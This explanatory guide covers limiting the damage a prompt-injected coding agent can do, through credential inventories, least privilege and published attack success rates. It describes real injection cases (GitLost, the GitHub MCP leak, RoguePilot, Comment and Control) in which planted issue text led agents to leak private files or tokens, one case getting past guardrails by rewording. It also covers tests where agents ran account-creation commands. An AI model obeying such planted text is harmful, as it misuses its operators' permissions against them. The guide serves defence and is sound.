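# Limiting what a hijacked coding agent can do: account creation, email and credentials

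## Why planted text can use an agent's permissions

An AI coding agent is a language model that does software work by calling tools. It reads files, runs shell commands, edits code and opens pull requests (proposed changes to a repository). It can also send email or manage cloud accounts if someone has connected those services. Companies give agents permissions to act because a model that can only write text cannot repair a broken build. But agents also read material that strangers can write, such as bug reports and web pages, and a language model cannot reliably treat that material only as information. If an attacker plants an instruction there, the agent may carry it out using the company's permissions. This is called prompt injection. A hijacked action is one that the agent takes because of planted text rather than because its user asked for it.

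### The agent loop

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, define an agent as a system in which a model calls tools in a loop to work towards a task that a user has stated in ordinary language. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. Other coding agents work in much the same way.

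1. The user gives a task, for instance to look through the open issues and fix the easy ones.
2. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt from the maker's instructions, a description of the available tools, some facts about the machine and the user's task. It sends this to the model.
3. The model returns either a final answer or a proposed tool call, such as a request to read a file.
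4. The harness runs the call, if its permission rules allow it.
5. The harness appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which proposes the next call.

The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user instead of another call. Bolin notes that a single turn could contain hundreds of calls before that happens.

The model does not access files or the network directly. It produces text, and the harness acts on that text, so a call that the harness refuses does not happen. In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt, and earlier messages and tool results remain in it when the user makes a new request. A paragraph that the agent read early in a session can therefore influence a much later call, at least until the harness condenses the history to save space.

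Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, describes the model choosing each step based on what it learned from the previous one. This makes an agent useful for tasks that nobody has broken down in advance. It also means that anyone who writes text the agent reads can influence what it does next.

### Where the planted instruction enters

Planted text reaches the agent through tool results. When the agent requests an issue, for example, the harness fetches it and adds text written by a stranger to the same prompt as the user's task. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines prompt injection as instructions in external content meant to make the model do something its user did not request.

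The harness can hint to the model how much weight to give different pieces of text. Codex, for example, does this by attaching a role to each message in its initial prompt. But the role is only a hint, and the model may not follow it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers solved that older problem with parameterised queries, which pass input to a database in a way that prevents it from ever being interpreted as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they only process a sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and predict the next one. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection.

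Strictly separating instructions from data would also make agents less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents have to follow some instructions in what they read. A tool's documentation is meant to change an agent's behaviour, and an issue that depends on another may properly lead the agent to read both. Whether an agent should follow such an instruction depends on where it came from and how much it changes the task, and current agents have poor information about where instructions come from.

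*GitLost*, Levi's report for the security company Noma Security, describes a complete attack of this kind, demonstrated in July 2026 on GitHub Agentic Workflows. In this service, a team describes an automated job in plain language, and an AI agent runs it when something happens in a repository. The job tested started when an issue was assigned to someone. The agent read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Levi's team, posing as a stranger, opened an issue in the public repository that looked like an ordinary request from a sales executive. An automation assigned the issue, and the agent then fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment.

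The stranger needed no password, token or membership of the organisation. GitHub had guardrails against this kind of leak, but Levi reports that a small change of wording got past them. Noma, which sells access controls for agents, ran the attack on test repositories. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack works under that configuration, but not how many organisations have a similar one.

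This kind of attack predates this service and affects tools from more than one maker. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on an agent connected to a developer's own GitHub account. The developer asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues in a public repository. The agent found a planted issue there and copied personal details from private repositories into a public pull request. None of the tools involved was malicious or broken, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing its server. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee Security, another security firm, used public issues to demonstrate attacks on coding tools from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The makers have released fixes, but Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

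### A hijacked agent compared with a stolen token

A token is a string of characters that a program presents to a service in place of a password. An attacker who steals one can use it from their own computer. In the GitLost case, the agent used the token on the stranger's behalf, and the token never left the place where the company had put it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of systems built from several agents, lists stealing a token and getting an agent to use it for an attacker as separate threats.

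Several good defences against token theft do nothing about a hijack. Requests from an unfamiliar address often reveal a stolen token. A company can also tie a token to one machine, so that a copy is useless elsewhere, or cancel the token and issue a new one. But a hijacked agent sends its requests from the usual machine under the usual account, and if the company replaces the token, the agent receives the new one and may read the same issue again.

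An attacker can also use a hijacked agent to steal credentials. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) describes a flaw in GitHub's cloud development environment that Orca Security found and Microsoft has since patched. Text planted in a GitHub issue could lead the Copilot agent to send a repository token to a server the attacker controlled. The attacker could then do everything the token permitted, without the agent, for as long as the token stayed valid.

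### The confused deputy

This kind of failure, known as the confused deputy problem, was described long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user presumably had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

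The compiler was a deputy because it acted for others with authority of its own, and it was confused because it had no way to separate the user's authority from the authority that came with its directory. Hardy observes that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when somebody granted the compiler the extra permission.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) turns the story into a definition. Let a privilege be a pair (*o*, *r*), an object and a right over it, and let Priv(*X*) be the set of privileges that *X* holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user *U* and a deputy *D* such that:

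- (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*);
- (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*);
- *U* sends *D* a request;
- *D* exercises (*o*, *r*) as a consequence of that request.

In the GitLost case, *U* is the stranger, *D* is the agent, the privilege is reading a private repository, and the request is the issue's text.

The same work explains why the receiving system accepts the request. Whoever holds an ordinary token *t* may exercise every privilege in Priv(*t*). The service checks that the token is genuine and that it covers the operation, and in a hijack both checks pass. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without telling it that the user authorised only reading. The payment service receives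 a valid credential and pays. It can identify the program making the call, but it cannot tell that the user never authorised a payment.

That paper also describes how agents differ from Hardy's compiler. An agent's decision depends on its prompt and partly on chance, its authority may pass through a chain of people, agents and services, and the hostile request comes inside a document instead of as a direct call to the program. Chance is probably the most troublesome difference for someone setting permissions, because nobody can list every call an agent might propose. With enough work, someone could have examined every line in the compiler that wrote to a file.

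One remedy is to let the agent do only what its user may do. This works in the case described in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), where an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary and the agent can open the personnel database but the employee cannot. It would not have stopped the Invariant Labs demonstration, where the user owned the private repositories and the agent never exceeded the user's rights. David C passes on a stricter rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent that had just read a stranger's issue could then do no more than the stranger could. This rule would have stopped both demonstrations, but it is demanding, because much of an agent's value comes from reading outside material and then using its privileges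 to act on it.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object it names. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file and would write debugging output only with a ticket that the user supplied. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) argues that coding harnesses don't separate permissions this way, because shell commands, stored credentials and network connections all run under a single authority. Tickets would limit what a hijacked agent could do, but it could still use the wrong one as long as a model picks the ticket after reading the user's words and the attacker's in one prompt. This is roughly what David C means when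 he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

### Identity, credential, scope and effective authority

Four terms describe what an agent may do. The example in the table is an agent that fixes bugs in one repository and runs on a developer's laptop.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The account under which a system authorises and records a request | An account that belongs to the agent alone, or the developer's own account |
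| Credential | A password, key or token that proves an identity to a system | A repository token |
| Scope | The resources and operations that a credential permits | Reading and writing code in that one repository |
| Effective authority | Everything the agent can do with the credentials that people gave it and those it can find | That repository, and also the cloud account whose key lies in a file on the laptop |

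The identity an agent uses determines whose name appears in the records. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives authorisations a principal, and describe it as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". If an agent works under a developer's account, the service's log alone may not show whether the developer or the agent created a user or deleted a branch.

In the notation above, the scope of a token *t* is Priv(*t*), and an agent's effective authority is the union of Priv(*t*) over every credential *t* within its reach. Narrowing one token therefore achieves little if a broader key is in the next directory. Anthropic writes of Claude Code's access to a user's terminal: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." This includes every service that the developer's command-line programs are already logged in to, subject to whatever the harness blocks or asks about.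 Someone who judges an agent's permissions by the token in its configuration file may see only a small part of them.

### Least privilege when the task is not known in advance

The standard principle for limiting authority also comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper. In a passage reprinted on the security blog Shostack + Friends (2005), they say that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires, mainly to limit damage from accidents or errors. They add that having fewer privileged programs reduces unintended interactions and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. The argument does not depend on why a program misbehaves, so it applies unchanged to a hijacked agent.

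Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an Android app, a comparison made by Christodorescu and colleagues. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs, and an analyst can read the code to check whether it needs them. An agent has no such code, only a request in ordinary language, which may be vague and may change. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on a particular GitLab issue that the work is finished. Least privilege would let the agent only open that issue's page and write in its comment box, but nobody could have written that rule before the user typed the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, some process has to work out new permissions, and by then the agent's prompt contains text from the issue page, which a stranger may have written. Clearing the prompt first would be safe, but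 the agent would lose everything it had learned. Christodorescu and colleagues treat revising permissions securely in mid-task as an open research problem.

Many agents, however, do one narrow job repeatedly, and an administrator can set their permissions much as for a fixed program. The GitLost agent, for example, answered issues in a public repository. With a token restricted to that repository, it would have had no private data to publish. Some rules also work without the administrator having to predict the task. Invariant Labs, which finds ordinary token permissions too rigid and sells an alternative, proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. The agent's first call determines which one, so an agent that has opened a public repository's issues cannot then open a private repository.

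### The chance of a hijack and the damage it can do

David C concludes that defenders can reduce the likelihood or impact of prompt injection but should not count on eliminating it. Reducing its likelihood takes different measures from reducing its impact.

Training a model to discount instructions in retrieved text, marking outside content and filtering it all make a hijack less likely. Their success rate has to be measured, but even a high one leaves a gap. Christodorescu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a check that correctly refuses 99% of the time, leaving 1% for an attacker to exploit. If attempts were independent, a hundred of them would give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. Repeated attempts are also easy, since opening an issue takes almost no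 effort. UT Austin's course slides, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, add that a defence written only into the prompt relies on the component under attack to police itself.

Giving an agent narrower credentials and fewer tools reduces the damage it can do if hijacked. Sandboxes, which restrict the files and network addresses it can reach, and human approval for selected actions also reduce the damage. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie successfully, so a separate system caps the refunds.

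David C measures the impact of prompt injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This measure requires no knowledge of the model. A better model makes that outcome less likely but no less severe. Removing the agent's permission to create accounts stops a hijacked agent from creating them, however readily the model obeys the attacker, provided that no other credential within the agent's reach restores that permission.

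## List everything the agent can reach

An agent can use credentials that nobody meant to give it, so anyone judging its permissions needs to list everything it can reach, not only what appears in its configuration file.

### Making the inventory

1. Write down the agent's task in one sentence, where it runs, and who can write the text it reads.
2. List every credential, tool and connected service that people have given it.
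3. Sign in to the machine under the account the agent uses and look for other credentials. They may be in environment variables (named values that a computer passes to the programs it starts), configuration files, logged-in command-line programs, saved approvals, old chat transcripts, or the files and history of a repository.
4. For each credential, record the seven entries in the table below. Leave out the secret value itself, or the inventory becomes another place to steal it from.
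5. Check which further credentials each one opens, add those, and repeat until the list stops growing.
6. Mark what the task needs.

| Entry | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The person, agent or shared account whose name the service will log | Actions under a developer's name look like the developer's own |
| Scope | The resources and operations, as the service itself reports them | A token's label may be wrong or out of date |
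| Lifetime | The expiry date, or "none" | A stolen copy can work until then |
| Storage place | Every file, variable and secret store that holds a copy | Deleting one copy leaves the others |
| Revoker | The person or team able to cancel it | Somebody will need to find them quickly during a hijack |
| Account administration | Whether it can create accounts, assign roles, or issue or reset credentials | An attacker could gain access that outlasts the agent's own |
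| Outgoing messages | Whether it can send mail, post comments, open pull requests or make web requests | Each of these can carry data to an outsider |

The fifth step is the easiest to skip. An agent with a token that can only read code may find a database password in that code, and the password may open customer records. Passwords and other secrets are left in code often enough to plan for. According to GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), internal repositories are six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets written directly into files. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Still, permission to read private repositories should count as possible access to any credentials they contain.

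The step can be written as a small calculation. Let *C*₀ be the credentials that the agent holds or can find at the start, and let *R*(*t*) be the credentials that a holder of *t* can read, reset or issue. Each round adds the new ones:

*C*ₙ₊₁ = *C*ₙ ∪ ⋃ *R*(*t*), taken over every *t* in *C*ₙ

The list is complete when a round adds nothing, and the agent's effective authority is the union of Priv(*t*) over that final set. An agent that can administer accounts can issue new credentials indefinitely, so instead of listing each one, the administrator can record the greatest authority that a new account could receive.

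Some combinations of access deserve their own mark in the inventory. Microsoft (2026) recommends that an AI workflow never have all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and a way to change things or communicate externally. The inventory shows whether an agent breaks this rule only if the last two columns include indirect routes. For instance, if the ticketing system automatically emails ticket comments to customers, an agent that can comment on tickets can send messages externally even without a mail tool.

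### A developer's laptop

An agent on a laptop usually runs under the developer's own account, so its reach depends on the harness and any sandbox. Software Mansion, a software development company, says in its guide to coding agents that many products broadly allow reading but ask for approval before the agent writes files, runs shell commands or uses the network. Details differ between products, so the administrator has to check the settings of the one in use.

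What the agent can read without approval matters most for the inventory. A rule that requires approval for each write does not stop the agent from reading a key in a configuration file, and the file's text then enters its prompt. Developers also loosen the rules as they work. The security company UpGuard examined Claude Code settings files and found that 21.3% let the agent run curl, a transfer program that can download scripts from the internet or upload local secrets to it. A rule that allows curl belongs in the inventory as a permission to send data out, although it contains no credential.

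The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from the security organisation OWASP equates a compromised agent with a compromised workstation if the agent has full developer permissions and runs actions without asking. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, a demonstration from Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN), Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked Claude Code to get an unfamiliar project running. This gave an attacker an interactive shell under the developer's own account. The attacker could then read every secret in the environment, which in the example included keys for Anthropic, Amazon's cloud and GitHub, and could install a way back in before the shell closed.

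This proof of concept shows that the scope column entry for a laptop agent without a sandbox is everything the developer could do at that keyboard, including any cloud administration that the developer's programs are logged in to perform. It doesn't show how often real attackers succeed.

### Passwords in saved approvals

Coding agents also leave credentials in places where developers may not think to look. Claude Code asks before running most shell commands. When a developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves an allow rule in a settings file inside the project folder. If the rule records an exact command that includes a password, the file now contains that password in plain text.

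The file should stay on the developer's machine. According to GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*, Claude Code adds it to the developer's personal ignore list for Git, the system that tracks changes to code. That list isn't copied with the project, so it doesn't protect the file on another machine. It also doesn't help if Git was already tracking the file.

In early November 2026 the security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for leaked secrets. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports its widest count as 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. That count covers the local settings file, older versions of it, a settings file that teams share deliberately, and saved chat transcripts. Apiiro found 104,185 current copies of the local file, of which 1,122 (about 1%) contained a total of 1,379 distinct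 secrets. The share among files that stayed on developers' laptops is unknown.

More than a third of those 1,379 secrets were for direct access to a database. Another 43 were server logins, some with the root (full administrator) password, and 23 were keys for Amazon's cloud. Apiiro did not test whether the credentials worked, though one organisation confirmed that its key had been live.

GitGuardian instead measured everything that people pushed to GitHub between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including files they later removed. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found 31,088 distinct credentials in 23,276 projects, and that 5,343 of the credentials (about one in six) worked when GitGuardian detected them. Monthly leaks fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian does not know why.

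How the files became public is in dispute. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand and checked them in, because Claude Code sets Git to ignore the file when it creates it. GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret inside a rule of the exact form that the permission prompt writes. This is strong evidence that people didn't type the rules themselves, but it doesn't show who added the files to Git. Apiiro has some evidence on who did. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports Apiiro's finding that Claude co-authored the commit (saved change) that altered the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories. Cherny says that Anthropic is looking into ways to prevent the problem, including basic secret scanning.

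Someone making an inventory cannot rely on a scanner to find these passwords. Scanners mostly look for recognisable key formats, and a password inside a command may look like any other word. Gitleaks and TruffleHog, two popular scanners, both missed 215 of Apiiro's 1,122 files. A person should also read the saved rules and look for copies outside the repository. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes a scan of about 46,500 published software packages that found the settings file in 428 of them, with live credentials in 33 files. GitGuardian found a single token in 559 versions of one public Docker image, a ready-made software bundle.

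When a rule contains a password, the owner has to replace the password as well as delete the rule, because copies may survive in the project's history or on someone else's machine. GitLab recommends adding the settings file to each repository's own ignore list, which is shared with the project. Its paid plans also let a team block uploads of any file with that name. The block applies only to newly added files, so the team has to remove existing copies first.

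An agent that can read its project folder can usually read the settings file too, including any passwords saved there. If a developer saved a password in March and used it only once, an agent hijacked by a stranger's text in June may still be able to read it, even if the file never leaked to the public.

### Automated build jobs

Many teams run agents inside build jobs, which are automated tasks that start when something happens in a repository. GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for this, runs each job on a computer called a runner, often a temporary virtual machine. According to Microsoft, a runner may receive the repository's contents, a GitHub token, cloud credentials, package-publishing tokens, and keys for outside services, depending on how the team configured the job. An agent on the same runner may be able to access these while it reads an issue or pull request from a stranger.

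Three groups of researchers extracted credentials from such jobs in 2026. In April, the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack he named "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked against products from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The hijacked agents sent the credentials out through GitHub, for instance in a public comment, so the attacker needed no server to receive them. Two of the products ran automatically when the hostile text arrived, but Copilot ran only after somebody assigned the issue to it.

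Microsoft's researchers then tested Anthropic's general-purpose agent for GitHub Actions. Anthropic had put the agent's shell in a sandbox and removed secrets from its environment, but the file-reading tool ran outside that sandbox. In Microsoft's lab test, a hijacked agent used this tool to read the job's Anthropic key.

Elad Meged of Novee Security, the firm behind the public-issue attacks mentioned earlier, presented them in full at the Black Hat conference in August. He tested each maker's agent on that maker's own repository with default settings, so the makers could not blame a careless customer (Witts, 2026, *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*). *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) lists the makers' responses, and Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* identifies the tokens that Guan obtained.

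| Research | Product | What the attacker gained | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control, April | Claude Code Security Review | Anthropic key and GitHub token | Anthropic rated it critical and blocked one tool |
| | Gemini CLI Action | Gemini key | Google added protective wording to the agent's instructions |
| | GitHub Copilot Agent | Four credentials, including a GitHub token and a Copilot token | GitHub called it a known architectural limitation |
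| Microsoft, published June | Claude Code GitHub Action | Anthropic key, and potentially others on the runner | Anthropic blocked the file-reading route in version 2.1.128 |
| Novee Security, August | Claude Code | Code execution; GitHub and Anthropic credentials | Anthropic issued several patches |
| | Gemini CLI | Credentials that could lead to tampering with released software | Google rated it 10 out of 10 and changed its trust rules for unattended runs |
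| | Codex | Control of a second run with more privileges | OpenAI split the work into isolated jobs |

Witts reports that the makers have patched all of Novee's findings, but past patches give less reason for confidence. Meged found a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub agent, then two more, each after Anthropic had fixed the one before. Guan told SecurityWeek that his attack on Anthropic's review tool still worked in principle after the fix, with different wording, although he did not attempt a full bypass. Google's first response left the Gemini agent with the same tools.

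Several of these fixes closed one route to a credential but left the credential in the job. An inventory should list every secret on the runner as reachable, even if the product is meant to hide it from the agent's shell. Redesigns such as OpenAI's separate jobs are a better reason to shorten the list, but only after someone has checked that the job that reads strangers' text holds fewer credentials. According to Techzine, GitHub's March roadmap for Actions includes secrets with a narrower scope and a firewall for outgoing traffic, but neither protects a job until GitHub releases it and the team turns it on.

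A token in a build job can also put the software's users at risk. In December 2025, Cline, an open-source coding tool, began using an agent to sort new issues on its repository. In *Clinejection*, the researcher adnanthekhan found that the agent ran with broad privileges and that any stranger with a GitHub account could have used it to compromise Cline's production releases. Sorting issues does not require permission to publish software. For each build job, the inventory should therefore record whether any credential can publish a package or alter a release, and whether the job shares anything with another job that can do either.

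### Agents that a vendor hosts

When the maker runs the agent on its own computers, the developer's files and logged-in programs are normally out of reach. The inventory then depends mostly on what the maker's service connects to. Anthropic documents these defaults for cloud sessions of Claude Code:

- The session has limited network access, which the customer can turn off entirely or restrict to chosen domains.
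- The sandbox holds a credential of limited scope. A proxy outside the sandbox exchanges it for the user's real GitHub token.
- The agent can push changes only to the branch (separate line of work) that it is currently working on.
- Anthropic logs the operations and shuts the environment down when the session ends.

This arrangement makes the real token hard to steal because it never enters the agent's environment. The agent can still use whatever the proxy permits, so the inventory should list its GitHub access, with the proxy's limits as the scope and the user as the identity if GitHub records the user's name.

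Anthropic also offers Remote Control, which lets a person use a web page to direct a Claude Code process on their own computer. The agent runs commands and accesses files on that computer, so its inventory is the same as a local agent's, even though it looks like a hosted agent in the browser.

### Cloud, database, ticketing and mail

Connected services add authority in any of these settings. Many agents reach them through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools to a model. These servers need credentials for the services behind them, and GitGuardian counted more than 24,000 secrets exposed through MCP servers in their first full year of adoption. The inventory needs to include each server's credentials as well as the tools it offers the agent. A tool labelled "look up customer" may run on a database account that can delete every customer record.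 If the agent can read that account's credentials in the server's configuration file, it can use the account directly and is no longer limited to lookups.

The administrator should check whether a cloud role can create users, attach roles or issue keys, since any of these can lead to more authority. Database accounts need the same check because some can create other users. The administrator should also check which database each password opens. The credentials Apiiro obtained included a database vendor's own key, which gave management access to the vendor's cloud, and the owner password for a medical-records application's database.

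Ticketing systems usually give an agent less direct power, but customers and other outsiders can often write in them, so they belong in the first step of the inventory too. A mail tool needs separate entries for reading and sending that record which mailboxes the agent can read, whose name appears on its messages, and which addresses it can write to. An agent that can read a mailbox may be able to control any account whose password-reset links arrive there.

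Some services give an agent much less access. GitLab says that its assistant, GitLab Duo, can guide an owner through changing a group's settings but cannot change them itself, because it has read-only access to them. In the inventory, the account administration entry for those settings would be "no".

The entries can also change without anyone editing the agent's configuration. OWASP warns that an MCP server can alter its tool definitions after a user has approved them. A new version of a coding agent may change its defaults. Meged advises people who deploy agents, "Read the defaults, not the documentation." An administrator should read both and repeat the inventory after an update, a new connection or a change of task.

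### An example inventory

In an invented example, a company has 40 repositories, some private, and uses an agent to answer issues in the public ones. When a stranger opens an issue, a build job starts, and the agent reads the issue and the relevant code, then posts a reply as a comment. Over time, people have given the agent more access than this task requires.

| Access | What it permits | Account administration | Outgoing messages | Needed to answer issues? |
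|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository token | Reading and writing code, issues and pull requests in all 40 repositories | No | Yes, through comments and pull requests | In part: reading code and commenting on issues in the public repositories |
| Root on the build machine | Reading and changing everything on the machine | Yes, for accounts on that machine | Yes, to any network address the machine can reach | No |
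| Cloud role | Managing users in the company's cloud account | Yes | No | No |
| Staging database password | Reading and writing the database that the company uses for testing | No | No | No |
| Mail tool | Reading the support mailbox and sending to any address | Indirectly, if password-reset links arrive there | Yes | No, because replies go in the issue |

The remaining entries show whom the records will name and who would have to act if something went wrong.

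| Access | Identity | Lifetime | Storage place | Revoker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository token | The engineer who set up the agent | 90 days | An environment variable in the build job | That engineer or a repository administrator |
| Root on the build machine | The machine's root account | As long as the job runs as root | No separate credential | The team that runs the build machines |
| Cloud role | A role that every job on the machine shares | No end date | The cloud provider gives the machine temporary keys on request | A cloud administrator |
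| Staging database password | A shared test account | No end date | A configuration file on the machine | The database team |
| Mail tool | The support mailbox | Until someone disconnects it | The tool's configuration on the machine | The mail administrator |

The task needs only part of one of the five. If the company later wanted the agent to answer support mail too, the agent would need some access to the mailbox, but still not permission to email arbitrary addresses.

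The rows also affect each other. The cloud role belongs to the machine, so an agent that can run commands there could still use the role after its cloud tool was removed. A cloud administrator would have to take the role off the machine or give the agent a different machine. Root access lets the agent read the database password and the mail tool's configuration, even if the harness restricts its tools. With write access to all 40 repositories, the agent may also be able to change their build jobs, some of which could hold credentials that appear in neither table. The company has to check those jobs before it can call the inventory complete.

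## Judge how likely the agent is to obey planted instructions

Administrators can judge how likely a hijack is from tests in which researchers plant instructions and count how often agents carry them out. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Published rates run from 0% to more than 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests. A rate means little without details of the model, the software around it, the attacker, the number of attempts, any safeguards and how the researchers defined success.

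### A government test from January 2025

The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the test, which used simulated office, travel, chat and banking tools. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Staff from the US institute and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for this model and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack worked 81% of the time.

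The institute also chose five hijacked actions and attempted each one 25 times. In the phishing action, the agent had to email everyone the user was meeting that day, with a personalised message and a link the attacker could control. Across the five actions, the average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% after 25. Rates varied widely between actions, so the rate for phishing could differ substantially from these averages.

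The figures are out of date, but the jump from 11% to 81% is still a reason to ask whether a test used old attacks or ones written for the model being tested.

### AIShellJack, the baseline for coding agents

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a program called AIShellJack to test two coding editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They wrote 314 test instructions covering 70 attack techniques from a public catalogue maintained by MITRE. They planted each instruction in a coding rule file, which sets out a project's conventions and which developers often download from strangers. Then they asked the agent to reorganise one of five open-source codebases according to the rules. They ran each test once, with automatic approval switched on so that nobody had to confirm commands.

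In Cursor's Auto mode, where Cursor chooses the model, the attacks succeeded between 66.9% and 84.1% of the time, depending on the codebase. The average success rate was 71.5% for privilege escalation (gaining more rights than the attacker started with) and 62.7% for persistence (keeping access after the initial break-in).

The researchers compared editors and models on one of the codebases, a TypeScript project. Three of the test instructions for that project were about accounts on the local machine.

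| Editor and model | All attacks | Local-account tests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Auto mode | 83.4% | 3 of 3 |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% (73.9% elsewhere in the paper) | 3 of 3 |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 3 of 3 |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% | 2 of 3 |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 1 of 3 |

Gemini obeyed planted instructions more often than Claude in Cursor and less often in Copilot. An administrator therefore can't assume that a model's rate in one product holds in another.

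These rates are high partly because the instructions were in a rule file, which an agent is supposed to follow, unlike an issue from a stranger. The wording of the planted text also mattered. On a subset of 20 tests, the attack still succeeded 15 to 19 times when the user's request was changed, but two changes to the planted text cut the successes to 0 and 1. A different attacker could therefore have had a very different success rate with the same agents.

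Liu and colleagues also tried planted text that told the agent to put the command into a source file. In 277 of 314 tests (88.2%), the agent wrote a file containing the harmful code, which would execute when a developer ran the program. Requiring approval for the agent's own shell commands would not prevent that.

### What the study shows about account creation

Five of the 314 test instructions called for the Linux command that adds a user. In Cursor's Auto mode, agents ran that command between 4 and 7 times per codebase. Some counts exceed five, presumably because an agent sometimes ran the command more than once in a test, so the counts can't be converted into a success rate. Most planted instructions only described the desired result in ordinary language, and the agent worked out the command. A filter that looks for dangerous commands in incoming text would miss them.

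In this study, Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that at least partly matched the expected one, whether or not it had its full effect. When they checked 339 of their 2,826 results by hand, they found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had fully carried out the intended action. That sample covered every kind of attack, so there is no separate figure for attacks involving accounts.

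The study also doesn't show that the agents created usable accounts, because the researchers recorded the commands and the changed code but not whether anyone could log in afterwards. Adding a Linux user normally requires administrator rights, and the new user needs a password or key before anyone can log in remotely. Even a working account on one Linux machine would give an attacker much less access than an administrator account in a company's cloud, which the attacker could use long after the agent had stopped. The study is good evidence that coding agents in 2025 would try to create an account in response to instructions in a file, but how often they would have given an attacker working access is unknown.

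### The 2026 public competition

The best recent evidence from human attackers comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average was 4.82% for agents using tools such as email, and 2.51% in coding scenarios, where attackers planted text in places such as code comments and pull request descriptions.

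Attackers in the competition had some advantages they would usually lack elsewhere. They could read the conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning step ("thinking") turned off. The researchers therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

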